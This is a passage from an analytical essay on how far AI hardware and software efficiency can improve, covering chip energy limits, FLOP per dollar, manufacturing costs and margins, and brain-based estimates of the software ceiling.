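| Rubin | 8-bit | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 150× |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 170× |
| TPU v7 | 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 130× |

These figures use peak speeds and the power of the chip alone. Nvidia says a full rack of 72 Rubin chips, with its processors and networking, draws up to 227 kW. At that power, the 4-bit figure falls to 1.1 × 10^13 operations per joule.

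There is more room for improvement at 4 bits than Ho and colleagues found for the H100 at 16 bits, even though chips have improved since, because of the rule that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. This rule implies that going from 16 to 4 bits should give 16 times as many operations per joule, but on Rubin it gives fewer than nine times as many, because the energy used for instructions and data movement doesn't shrink with the square of precision. If energy grew in proportion to the number of bits, the 16-bit ceiling would be four times higher, and the TPU v7 would be a factor of about 500 below it.

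*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist, describes a test chip that reached 9.6 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule, about a fiftieth of the physical limit, while running at 0.46 V with half of its input values set to zero. The chip measured 0.153 square millimetres, compared with 814 for the H100.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a 130-fold improvement would take about 14 years and a 310-fold improvement about 17. With the logarithmic damping used in *GATE*, the growth rate would halve after 10 to 12 years.

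### Gains that cannot be repeated

Much of the recent improvement came from changes that engineers can make only a few times. Dally breaks down a 5,000-fold rise in the inference speed of a single Nvidia chip between 2012 and 2024:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Lower precision, from 32 to 4 bits | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× |
| Better manufacturing processes | 3× |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× |
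| Larger chips | 2× |

Lower precision accounts for about 40% of the total increase in speed on a logarithmic scale, and smaller transistors for only about 13%. Energy efficiency rose about 1,250-fold, less than speed did, because the chips' power use also rose.

Going from 32 to 4 bits took three halvings, and only two more remain before numbers have a single bit. Under the square rule, those two would give a gain of at most a factor of 16, and each operation would carry less information. In an earlier talk reported by The Next Platform, Dally doubted that precision would go much below four bits, because accuracy then starts to suffer noticeably. At four bits the losses are still small. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting the language model DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to its 4-bit format changed benchmark scores by about 1%. But with a rival 4-bit format, a model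 needed 36% more training data to reach the same result, so extra computation can offset part of an apparent hardware gain.

More complex instructions have also achieved most of the energy savings they can. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules on Dally's example chip. When each instruction performed a single multiplication and addition, which takes 1.5 picojoules, this overhead was 20 times the energy used for the arithmetic. For an instruction that multiplies small matrices, the overhead is only 16% to 22% of the arithmetic energy, so eliminating it would save less than a fifth of the total.

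From the H100 to Rubin, operations per joule rose 5.4-fold when each chip is measured at the lowest precision it supports, which is 8 bits for the H100 and 4 bits for Rubin. At a fixed precision the gain was smaller, about 2.7-fold for 8-bit operations and only 23% for 16-bit operations. The 16-bit figure understates the underlying progress because Nvidia gave more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. The 8-bit figure is the better guide, and it implies that the move from 8 to 4 bits contributed a factor of two to the 5.4-fold gain.

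### Transistor size and the industry's roadmaps

Smaller transistors need less energy to switch and shorter wires to connect them, but they cannot be smaller than atoms. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all progress in speed among 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. It then forecast future speed by assuming that transistors would stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 nm, about the size of a silicon atom, and 3 nm, and that each core would always need a minimum number of transistors. In the forecast, transistors reach the size limit in about 2030 and the number of cores reaches its limit in about 2033. Performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

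Chips are already inside that band. AMD's MI325X reached 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision in October 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Rubin reaches 1.3 × 10^14. It is too early to say whether chips will stop there, but such a limit would matter less for AI than it once did, because the forecast did not cover low-precision units or stacked chips. Rubin's 4-bit speed is about 270 times its 32-bit speed.

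The transistor sizes in Epoch AI's forecast are also partly labels, because it used the names of manufacturing processes as a stand-in for size. On a "3 nm" process, the gates are about 48 nm apart. The 2022 edition of the industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems projects that this spacing will fall only to 38 nm by 2037, and that shrinking will level off around 2028. So the industry expects miniaturisation to slow at about the time Epoch AI forecast, but for practical reasons and at sizes far larger than an atom.

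The roadmap also projects much smaller gains in energy efficiency than Ho and colleagues do. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) calculate that under the roadmap the efficiency of conventional logic will improve only about twofold by 2037, or up to twelvefold if designers can lower the voltage well below the planned level. They project that the typical energy of a logic signal will bottom out around 2030 at 2 × 10^−16 J, nearly 50,000 kT. The energy of each channel inside a transistor will by then have fallen to about 30 kT, where thermal noise becomes a problem. A logic signal takes far more energy than that because each gate has several channels and must also drive its wiring and the gates that follow.

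Most of the disagreement is about energy per switch. On the H100, an average switch with its wire takes about 5 × 10^−17 J if a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle. Ho and colleagues' factor of 207 corresponds to cutting energy per switch by a factor of about 67 and switches per operation by a factor of about three. If energy per switch fell only by the factor of 2 to 12 that Frank and Edwards find, the same saving in switches would bring the overall improvement to roughly 6 to 37 times. Dally's estimate of another tenfold gain from hardware lies within that range. The factor of 207 is best understood as what CMOS might allow if someone solved the problems of very low voltage and very short wires, which nobody has a plan to do.

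Supply voltage has not fallen as far as expected. In MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, estimated that a logic operation used about 50,000 kT and expected this to fall to about 10,000 kT within a decade, mostly by lowering the supply voltage to 0.3 V. Chips still run at more than twice that voltage. Stanford's *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, the slides of a January 2026 talk by the computer architect John Hennessy, adds that the time between chip generations is growing and that on-chip memory is shrinking more slowly than logic. Stacking circuits in layers would shorten the wires, but the heat from the inner layers is hard to remove.

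### Ways past the CMOS limit

The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers chips that share four design choices: they are digital, keep memory separate from logic, represent bits by electric charge, and discard that charge after use.

**Reversible computing** reuses energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. In an ordinary chip, a gate connects a wire abruptly to a fixed voltage, which turns energy to heat however good the transistor is. Raising the voltage gradually, which engineers call adiabatic switching, reduces the loss, and taking twice as long roughly halves it. The circuit can then return most of the energy to the power supply, provided that its logic is reversible, so that it never has to erase a bit whose value can't be worked out from the bits it keeps. In principle, the loss can fall below the Landauer limit.

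Frank and Edwards calculate that adiabatic CMOS could perform about 100 times as many operations per joule as conventional CMOS at its best voltage, or about 400 times as many when both run at the same low voltage. These figures are for chips that run slowly at very low power, and they exclude the extra circuitry that reversible designs need. Slower chips also need more transistors to do the same work in the same time, which makes them expensive unless manufacturing gets cheaper. Leakage limits how far the energy loss can fall. Sandia sent a small test chip for manufacture in 2020, but its design for the resonating power supply, which has to recycle the energy, had run only in simulation at the time of the talk. In 2014 DeBenedictis expected no wide use before 2030, partly because engineers would need new design tools and new ways of thinking. None of the commercial chips compared above uses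 adiabatic CMOS.

**In-memory computing** reduces the energy used to move data by doing arithmetic where the numbers are stored. Most versions are also analog. Each memory cell holds a weight of the neural network as an electrical conductance, input voltages produce currents in proportion to the weights, and the currents add up on a shared wire, so a whole row of multiplications and additions happens at once. However, the cells are noisy and drift over time, converting between analog and digital signals takes energy, and if a model is too large for the chip, its weights still have to come from outside. In 2023 IBM researchers demonstrated a speech-recognition chip with 35 million such cells. It reached 1.2 × 10^13 operations per joule, which is close to Rubin's 4-bit figure but well below that of Dally's digital test chip.

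**Optical computing** uses light, which can cross a chip without charging a wire. Interfering beams can carry out the multiplications in a neural network using almost no energy. But optical components are micrometres across, hundreds of times larger than transistors, and most other steps still require converting the signal to electronics and back. In 2025 Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that ran standard neural networks at about 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 W. That is 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, fewer than an H100 performs. Light has been more useful for communication, and Google has linked its AI chips through optical switches since the TPU v4.

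The largest claimed energy savings are for **thermodynamic computers**, analog machines that use thermal noise instead of suppressing it. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) points out that the Landauer limit does not directly constrain continuous analog computation. In an idealised network that runs infinitely slowly, arithmetic needs no energy and only the memory uses energy. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) describes a simulated machine that learned to recognise handwritten digits. It would use an estimated 10^5 kT per image, while a digital chip would use about 5 × 10^12 kT, more than ten million times as much. The comparison assumes that the chip uses one picojoule for each multiplication and addition, about eight times what Rubin needs at 4 bits, and nobody had built the thermodynamic machine.

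Scaling such a device up may be harder than the digit experiment suggests. *The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat* (2026) proves that artificial neurons that compute with heat flows have a minimum error rate that no amount of energy can reduce. Errors build up from layer to layer, so the energy needed for reliable output at first rises in proportion to the number of layers, then grows without bound as the network approaches a maximum depth.

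## The limit on operations per dollar

Physics limits how many operations a chip can perform per joule, but buyers also pay for the chip itself. Its price depends on manufacturing costs and suppliers' profit margins, and the number of operations it performs for that price depends on how long it stays in use. An AI chip now costs several times as much as the power it will use over its lifetime. Power still sets the ceiling on FLOP per dollar, because buyers would have to pay for it even if chips were free.

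### The cost formula

FLOP per dollar is a chip's lifetime operations divided by its lifetime cost:

FLOP per dollar = F × T / (C + p × W × T)

Here F is the chip's speed in FLOP/s, T its working life in seconds, C its price, W its power in watts and p the price of a joule.

Ho and colleagues give figures for an H100, which sold for $30,000 in August 2023, lasts about five years and runs on industrial power at about $0.10 per kilowatt-hour (kWh). At 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second, five years of continuous use yields about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. Over those 43,800 hours, a chip running at 700 W uses about 30,700 kWh, which costs about $3,000. Dividing the operations by the $33,000 total for the chip and its power gives 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The figure of 10^18 from *GATE* counts only one year of use. A chip that sits idle two thirds of the time performs about a third as many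 operations per dollar.

If the H100 used no power, FLOP per dollar would rise by only 10%. But better energy efficiency can raise F as well as lower the power bill. Heat limits how fast a chip can run, so a design that needs less energy per operation can perform more operations within the same 700 W.

Running chips for longer also yields more operations per dollar. An H100 that ran for ten years would deliver 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, nearly twice as much. Owners retire chips early partly because newer ones are so much better. If hardware progress slowed, old chips would be worth running for longer, which would offset part of the slowdown.

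### The bound set by the price of power

The same formula can be written as a product:

FLOP per dollar = FLOP per joule × joules per dollar × power's share of total cost

At $0.10 per kWh, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules of electricity. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, and electricity makes up 9.3% of the total cost of using it. Multiplying these three numbers again gives 4.7 × 10^18 operations per dollar.

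If chips were free, power would be the only cost, and the H100's operations per dollar would rise by at most a factor of 11. Reaching the central estimate of the CMOS limit, 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, would multiply that by another 207. Together these give about 10^22 FLOP per dollar, roughly 2,000 times what the H100 achieves. The CMOS limit is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the bound could be anywhere from 2 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^22. If energy per switch falls only as far as Frank and Edwards calculate, the bound is much lower, between about 3 × 10^20 and 2 × 10^21.

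Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia charges large cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin, a 2026 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Powering the chip at 2,300 W for five years costs about $10,000. The table combines these costs with Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | Precision | FLOP per dollar | Bound with free chips at the CMOS limit | Room left |
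|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 4.7 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2,200× |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 9.7 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1,100× |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 4.2 × 10^19 | 4.2 × 10^22 | 1,000× |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 8.5 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2,000× |

Power makes up 15% of Rubin's lifetime cost, compared with 9% for the H100, because Rubin draws more than three times the power for less than twice the price. If power were free, Rubin would deliver 18% more FLOP per dollar.

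Power's share of the cost has been rising for a long time. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the FLOP per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years, but their energy efficiency only every 3.0 years. At those rates, power's share grows by about 10% a year and would go from 15% to 100% in about 19 years. Before then, growth in FLOP per dollar must slow to the pace of energy efficiency, unless power gets cheaper. This would happen even if chips were still far from the CMOS limit.

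Chips also need racks, processors and networking. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubin chips in about 556 racks. Morgan Stanley estimates that each rack costs $7.8 million, which puts the equipment at $4.3 billion. Five years of power adds about $440 million. Counting equipment and power but not the building, the site delivers 5.3 × 10^18 sixteen-bit FLOP per dollar, a little over half the figure for the chip alone.

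### What a figure of 10^24 would need

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI capped FLOP per dollar at 10^24, about 100 times the bound for 16-bit work. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a review of hardware's role in such forecasts, she assumed six orders of magnitude of progress by 2100 and considered this assumption probably the least informed part of her model.

Even if chips were free, reaching 10^24 FLOP per dollar with electricity at $0.10 per kWh would require 2.8 × 10^16 operations per joule. That is 96 times the central estimate of the CMOS limit at 16 bits and six times the estimate at 4 bits. The 4-bit gap is only slightly more than one standard deviation of the CMOS estimate. The required efficiency is thermodynamically possible, since it is about a thousandth of the ceiling that Forethought derived from the Landauer limit.

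Cheaper power could close the gap instead. Chips at the CMOS limit would reach 10^24 operations per dollar with power at 1.7 cents per kWh if the operations were 4-bit, or at 0.1 cents per kWh if they were 16-bit.

Adiabatic circuits might come close to what the forecast needs without cheaper power. If Rubin got the full twelvefold gain from lower voltage and the full hundredfold gain from adiabatic design that Frank and Edwards calculate, it would perform 1.8 × 10^16 four-bit operations per joule, about two thirds of the required number. At 16 bits it would fall short by a factor of 14. This calculation also assumes that silicon is free, although adiabatic circuits would need far more of it because they run so slowly.

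Cotra explained how the first part of the rise might happen. According to the summary in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 144-fold gain over about 20 years could combine a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, a factor of 6 from designs specialised for deep learning, and a factor of 8 from cheaper chips. If designs changed more slowly, manufacturers could spread development costs over more years and buyers could keep chips for longer. Economies of scale and further specialisation would also lower costs. This account of about two orders of magnitude is plausible, but it leaves a factor of about 7,000 for later technologies.

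### How operations have become cheaper

Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year since 2023 weights each operation by its precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as two 4-bit ones. Halving the precision therefore raises the estimate only if the chip's speed more than doubles. On this measure, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 performs about 200 times as well as the P100 of 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or 49% a year, the same as the pace since 2023.

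Nearly all of the gain came from new designs, since existing chips have hardly become cheaper. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Scarcity and regulation can affect the performance buyers get per dollar more than technology does. Nvidia slowed down the H20 to meet American export rules for China. The chip delivered only a third as much performance per dollar as the H100, but buyers still spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025.

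Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, and the H100 has 80 billion. At $55,000 for a Rubin and $30,000 for an H100, a dollar buys 2.3 times as many transistors in a Rubin. Each transistor also contributes 2.1 times as many 8-bit operations a second. At 16 bits, operations per transistor have not risen, so the whole gain in operations per dollar comes from cheaper transistors.

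Rubin's transistors, however, are spread over two dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits), each about as large as the H100's single die, plus two smaller tiles. Transistor density has therefore at most doubled in four years, half the pace of Moore's law, and the rest of the increase in transistor count came from using more silicon.

The latest gain in operations per dollar looks smaller for buyers of whole systems. Rubin's 4-bit speed is 2.3 times that of the GB300. The chips for a rack cost 57% more, according to Morgan Stanley data in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, so a dollar spent on chips buys about 50% more operations. But the price of a complete rack rose from about $4 million to $7.8 million, so a dollar spent on racks buys only about 20% more. Memory now costs about $2 million a rack, more than five times as much as before.

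Some of that extra spending buys performance that FLOP per dollar doesn't measure. When a model answers users, its speed is often limited by how fast the chip reads from memory, in which case extra arithmetic units would sit idle. Nvidia claims a Rubin rack produces text from one large reasoning model at a tenth of the cost of the GB200, an earlier Blackwell system. Such a gain comes from memory, networking and software as well as faster arithmetic, so forecasters who count only peak operations would miss much of it.

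### What a chip costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the manufacturing cost of a Blackwell chip that sells for $30,000 to $40,000. The figures below for memory and the remaining parts follow from Epoch AI's unit prices and total cost.

| Component | Cost per B200 |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (192 GB) | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
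| Losses from failed packaging | $1,000 |
| Logic dies | $900 |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 |

Packaging joins the logic dies and the stacks of memory into a single module. If it fails, the manufacturer has to throw away both.

The logic dies, which do all the arithmetic, account for about 3% of a B200's selling price. Epoch AI estimates that a finished silicon wafer costs $17,000. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, and if 60% of them work, the two dies in a B200 cost about $870. The wafer price already covers the factory and its lithography machines, which print the circuits. If more expensive lithography doubled the wafer price, it would add less than $1,000 to the cost of a chip that sells for $35,000. Rising factory costs are therefore a weak reason to expect FLOP per dollar to stall soon, though they would matter much more if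 margins disappeared.

Development costs more than the table suggests. Nvidia's chief executive at the time said the company had spent more than $10 billion on its modern chip designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000–$40,000*. Spread over roughly five million Blackwell chips, that is about $2,000 each, more than twice the cost of the logic dies.

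Memory has become by far the most expensive component. Epoch AI estimates that its share of AI chips' component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic's share stayed at 13% to 14%. The investment bank Bernstein expects the newest memory to reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027, compared with about $15 for the memory in a B200, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At that price, the 288 GB in a Rubin would cost about $15,000, more than twice as much as a whole B200.

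A shortage explains much of this increase. AI chips used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory produced in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that prices jumped in early 2026 because demand had outgrown supply. Much of the new price is probably profit for memory makers, which competition could eventually reduce as more factories open. Nvidia does not seem to expect the shortage to end soon. It had committed to $390 billion of future supplies by October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

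### How much lower margins could add

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8% in that quarter. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects 71% to 72% in the next one. At a margin of 75%, a chip sells for four times its direct cost, so if Nvidia sold at cost, a dollar would buy at most four times as many chips. The industry could get this gain from eliminating the margin only once, and improvement of 49% a year produces the same gain in about three and a half years.

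Industry-wide data give a similar limit. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, and the components cost about $52 billion. The two estimates cover slightly different sets of chips, but they suggest the same money would have bought a little under four times as many chips at component cost.

The gain would be smaller for a whole Rubin system. Cutting the chip price by three quarters would save about $3 million on a $7.8 million rack. With five years of power included, FLOP per dollar would rise by a factor of about 1.5, or about one year's normal progress. Cutting margins on memory and networking could raise it further, but the power bill would stay the same.

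Competition has already begun to reduce the price of computing for companies that design their own chips. By Epoch AI's measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much. Rubin, at $55,000, delivers about 4.2 times as much, although it is a much newer chip. The comparison overstates Google's and Amazon's advantage because the prices used for their chips don't include a profit margin for either company. Google has recently started to sell TPUs to other companies, which will presumably pay such a margin.

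Chip designers also use their margins to fund research. If competition drove margins close to zero, designers would have less money to spend on the next generation of chips, so a one-time drop in price could be followed by slower growth in operations per dollar.

Energy efficiency would be far more valuable if chip margins were low. Making an H100 costs about $3,100 by one analyst's estimate, almost exactly the cost of powering it for five years. If Nvidia sold Rubin at a quarter of its present price, power would account for 42% of lifetime cost, and even free chips could then raise FLOP per dollar only 2.4-fold.

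### Cheap manufacturing and cheap power

If robots built and ran chip factories with almost no human labour, chip prices could fall towards the cost of materials and energy. This would bring Rubin's FLOP per dollar closer to its limit without raising the limit, which is only about 6.5 times the current level with today's designs and power at $0.10 per kWh.

Owners now run chips at voltages that waste energy, because they have paid $55,000 for each chip and want as many operations from it as possible. If automated factories made chips cost almost nothing, owners could run many more of them slowly and at low voltage, using less energy per operation. Adiabatic circuits would become more attractive for the same reason. Automated factories could therefore help chips approach the CMOS limit and, with reversible designs, perhaps pass it.

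The limit is inversely proportional to the price of power. At one cent per kWh, it would be 10^23 FLOP per dollar for 16-bit work instead of 10^22. Ho and colleagues note that energy prices have fallen far more slowly than hardware prices. More efficient solar cells alone are unlikely to change this, since silicon cells are already close to their theoretical limit. But no physical law fixes the price of energy at its present level, and solar power could still get cheaper if panels, batteries and installation did. Automation might achieve that too, in which case the same robots could reduce both terms in the formula's denominator.

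Available energy would also become a constraint. In a summary of their paper, Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the CMOS limit could perform about 10^35 16-bit operations a year if they used as much energy as the whole world consumed in 2021. At $0.10 per kWh, that energy would cost about $14 trillion a year, more than a tenth of world output. A buyer near that scale would drive up the price of power, so the bound of 10^22 FLOP per dollar holds only while AI uses a modest part of the world's energy or energy supply grows along with AI's use.

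## The limit on software efficiency

The price of power limits how many operations a developer can buy, but better algorithms can get more out of each one until they reach the minimum amount of computation that each capability requires. Engineers can estimate the limits on energy from the physics of transistors, but nobody can calculate the minimum computation for anything like general intelligence. The main published estimate is that software efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, though much of that estimate is guesswork.

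### What a software ceiling means

Suppose that training a model to a certain standard took C0 operations with base-year algorithms, and that no possible algorithm could do it in fewer than Cmin. For that standard, software efficiency can rise to at most

Smax = C0 / Cmin

Training a model to a given standard must take some minimum number of operations, because operations come in whole numbers and a model can't learn from zero of them. This minimum is much lower for a model that only has to recognise handwritten digits than for one that has to do scientific research.

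Developers can also use better software to get more capability from the same compute, and the limit on these gains may be different. A computer of fixed size can run only a finite number of distinct programs, so one of them must be the most capable. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI can first automate AI research, software will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from this limit. They think the possible reduction in the compute needed for a fixed capability could be much smaller. Their view is plausible because, if that first system takes 10^28 FLOP to train, a reduction of 16 orders of magnitude would leave 10^12 FLOP, which an H100 performs in a millisecond.

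The limit on how much better software can make a model at a fixed amount of compute is hard to test. If software improved by 16 orders of magnitude, a model trained with 10^28 FLOP would match one trained with 10^44 FLOP using the old algorithms. Nobody could ever train the second model to compare them, because 10^44 FLOP is about a billion times what chips at the CMOS limit could perform in a year using all the world's energy.

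The downward limit, the minimum compute needed for a fixed capability, matters more for regulation. *The Closing Window* warns that governments could no longer control AI by controlling compute if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An estimate of the upward limit isn't enough to tell whether that can happen.

### Proven floors and presumed ones

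Finding an algorithm for a task shows that the task can be done in as many steps as the algorithm uses. Proving that a task needs at least a given number of steps is much harder, because the proof has to rule out every algorithm that uses fewer, including those nobody has thought of.

Proving such a floor is hard even for a task as simple as checking a list for duplicates. For decades, the best floors proved for general logic circuits on problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the length of the input, which is little more than the work of reading it. In late 2026 the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a higher floor inside a long proof by an OpenAI model, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. For a list of length n, the circuit needs at least n(log n)^a gates, where a is a positive constant. Williams described the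 problem as almost a black hole for research since the early 1970s. If a floor is this hard to prove for finding duplicates, a useful one for learning a language is a long way off.

The proof that Zamir and Williams were reading concerned matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The textbook method multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^3 operations, because each of the n^2 entries in the answer is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.81 by sharing calculations between entries. Later work lowered it to 2.3713, as Alman and Li (2026) recount. The highest proven lower bound was 2, because the answer has n^2 entries, and many researchers conjectured that the true exponent was 2.

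On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. An OpenAI paper in October had already shown that algorithms could get arbitrarily close to 2.25, and outside researchers re-proved that result, as Andreas Maier reported in November. The new paper rules out anything lower. Kasanmascheff outlines the argument, which starts with networks that check lists for repeats, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. If the exponent were below 9/4, fast matrix multiplication could compress many such networks into one too small to do the job, a contradiction. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, any exact method for multiplying n×n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for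 every n, however many additions it uses. The computer-checked version of the proof covers only methods that never divide.

The history of the matrix multiplication exponent shows that a slowdown does not necessarily mean a limit is near. Between 1987 and 2024 the exponent fell only from about 2.376 to 2.371, and theorists proved that broad generalisations of the standard technique could not get below about 2.31. A large improvement followed within two years, although a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that progress was nearly over. The slowdown came from the limits of the technique. Knowing the exponent also would not identify the best method for small matrices. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) noted that nobody had fully solved even the 3 × 3 case.

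The Exponential Time Hypothesis described a presumed lower limit on computing time that turned out not to exist. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each with at most three variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the time needed must grow exponentially with n, whatever the method, and hundreds of later studies relied on this. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, Computational Complexity. Anthropic published its own refutation the same day. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), OpenAI's proof passed a computer check, and its algorithm counts all the solutions, although it only needed to find out whether there is one.

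The new method isn't useful in practice. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The best earlier algorithm took about 1.307^n steps. Taken at face value, with natural logarithms, the new formula gives fewer steps only when n is above about 1.1 million, where the step count for either method has more than 130,000 digits. Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP that he expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

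Many researchers had expected matrix multiplication to have more room for improvement than the new floor allows, and many had expected 3-SAT to have less than the new algorithm shows. Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP in the same interview that he felt vindicated. Both problems are exactly defined and have been studied for decades, advantages that guesses about the minimum computation for intelligence lack.

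### What the proofs leave open about training

The matrix result limits how much AI software can gain from faster matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes 10^12 multiplications with the textbook method and at least 5 × 10^8 with any exact method, so a better exact method could reduce the number at most 2,000-fold at that size, or by 3.3 orders of magnitude.

The practical gain is likely to be far smaller. Algorithms with very low exponents tend to have such large fixed overheads that they would save time only on enormous matrices. To be practical, they must also move data around a chip efficiently. Each step of Strassen's method saves only an eighth of the multiplications and requires extra additions. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, 2% fewer than the 49 used by two steps of Strassen's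 method. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reports that the proof won't make ChatGPT or other AI tools any faster.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't limit how many matrix products a model needs, or how large they must be. Neural networks also tolerate approximate answers, which the theorem doesn't cover. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some parts of the network to process each piece of text, which roughly doubles training efficiency without a faster way to multiply matrices. A learning method that needed a thousandth as many examples would save about as much compute as the fastest multiplication the theorem allows at that matrix size. The 3-SAT result has even less bearing on training, which doesn't involve finding exact solutions to logical formulas.

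### An estimate based on the human brain

Mathematics gives no useful lower bound, so forecasters look for an existing system that learns more efficiently than AI, and people are the obvious candidate. Forethought's March 2025 research note bases its estimate on four premises.

The brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of one H100. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so everything a person learns by age 30 takes about 10^24 FLOP. At the H100's 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, that much computation would cost about $210,000.

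Forethought assumed that training compute would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which puts GPT-6's training run at 10^29 FLOP.

The note then assumes that each operation GPT-6 performs will be about as useful as one in a human brain. If so, GPT-6 will still have needed 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn, and software would have to improve by the same factor to match human learning.

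Finally, the note adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, an estimate from Davidson and Houlden, on the grounds that human learning is far from optimal. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The fuller paper that Davidson and Houlden published in August 2025 starts from a training run of 10^28 FLOP, so the gap to human learning is four orders of magnitude instead of five. They widen this to a range of two to six, and adding 4 to 10 more gives their total of 6 to 16, with a midpoint of 11. Both documents put the ceiling in the same place but measure the distance to it from different starting points. A developer who reached human-level research ability with 10^26 FLOP would start two orders of magnitude from human efficiency.

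The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are the product of seven separate factors:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a network of the brain's size | 10× to 100,000× |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3× to 10× |
| Better-quality material | 3× to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× |
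| Combining the best of human variation | 3× to 10× |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3× to 30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3× to 10× |

The largest factor comes from the Chinchilla rule, which a DeepMind team found in 2022. Under this rule, a language model best uses its training compute when it learns from about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) for each of its adjustable numbers. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, so by the same rule it would need 2 × 10^15 pieces of data. A person taking in one piece a second for 30 years would get only 10^9, about two million times too few. Davidson and Houlden calculate that a network following the rule could match the brain with four or five orders of magnitude less training compute.

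The brain has physical constraints that computers do not. Its signals travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts using only information from its neighbours, whereas a computer can update a whole network at once. The brain also cannot use the same learned number in many parts of a network, as a computer can.

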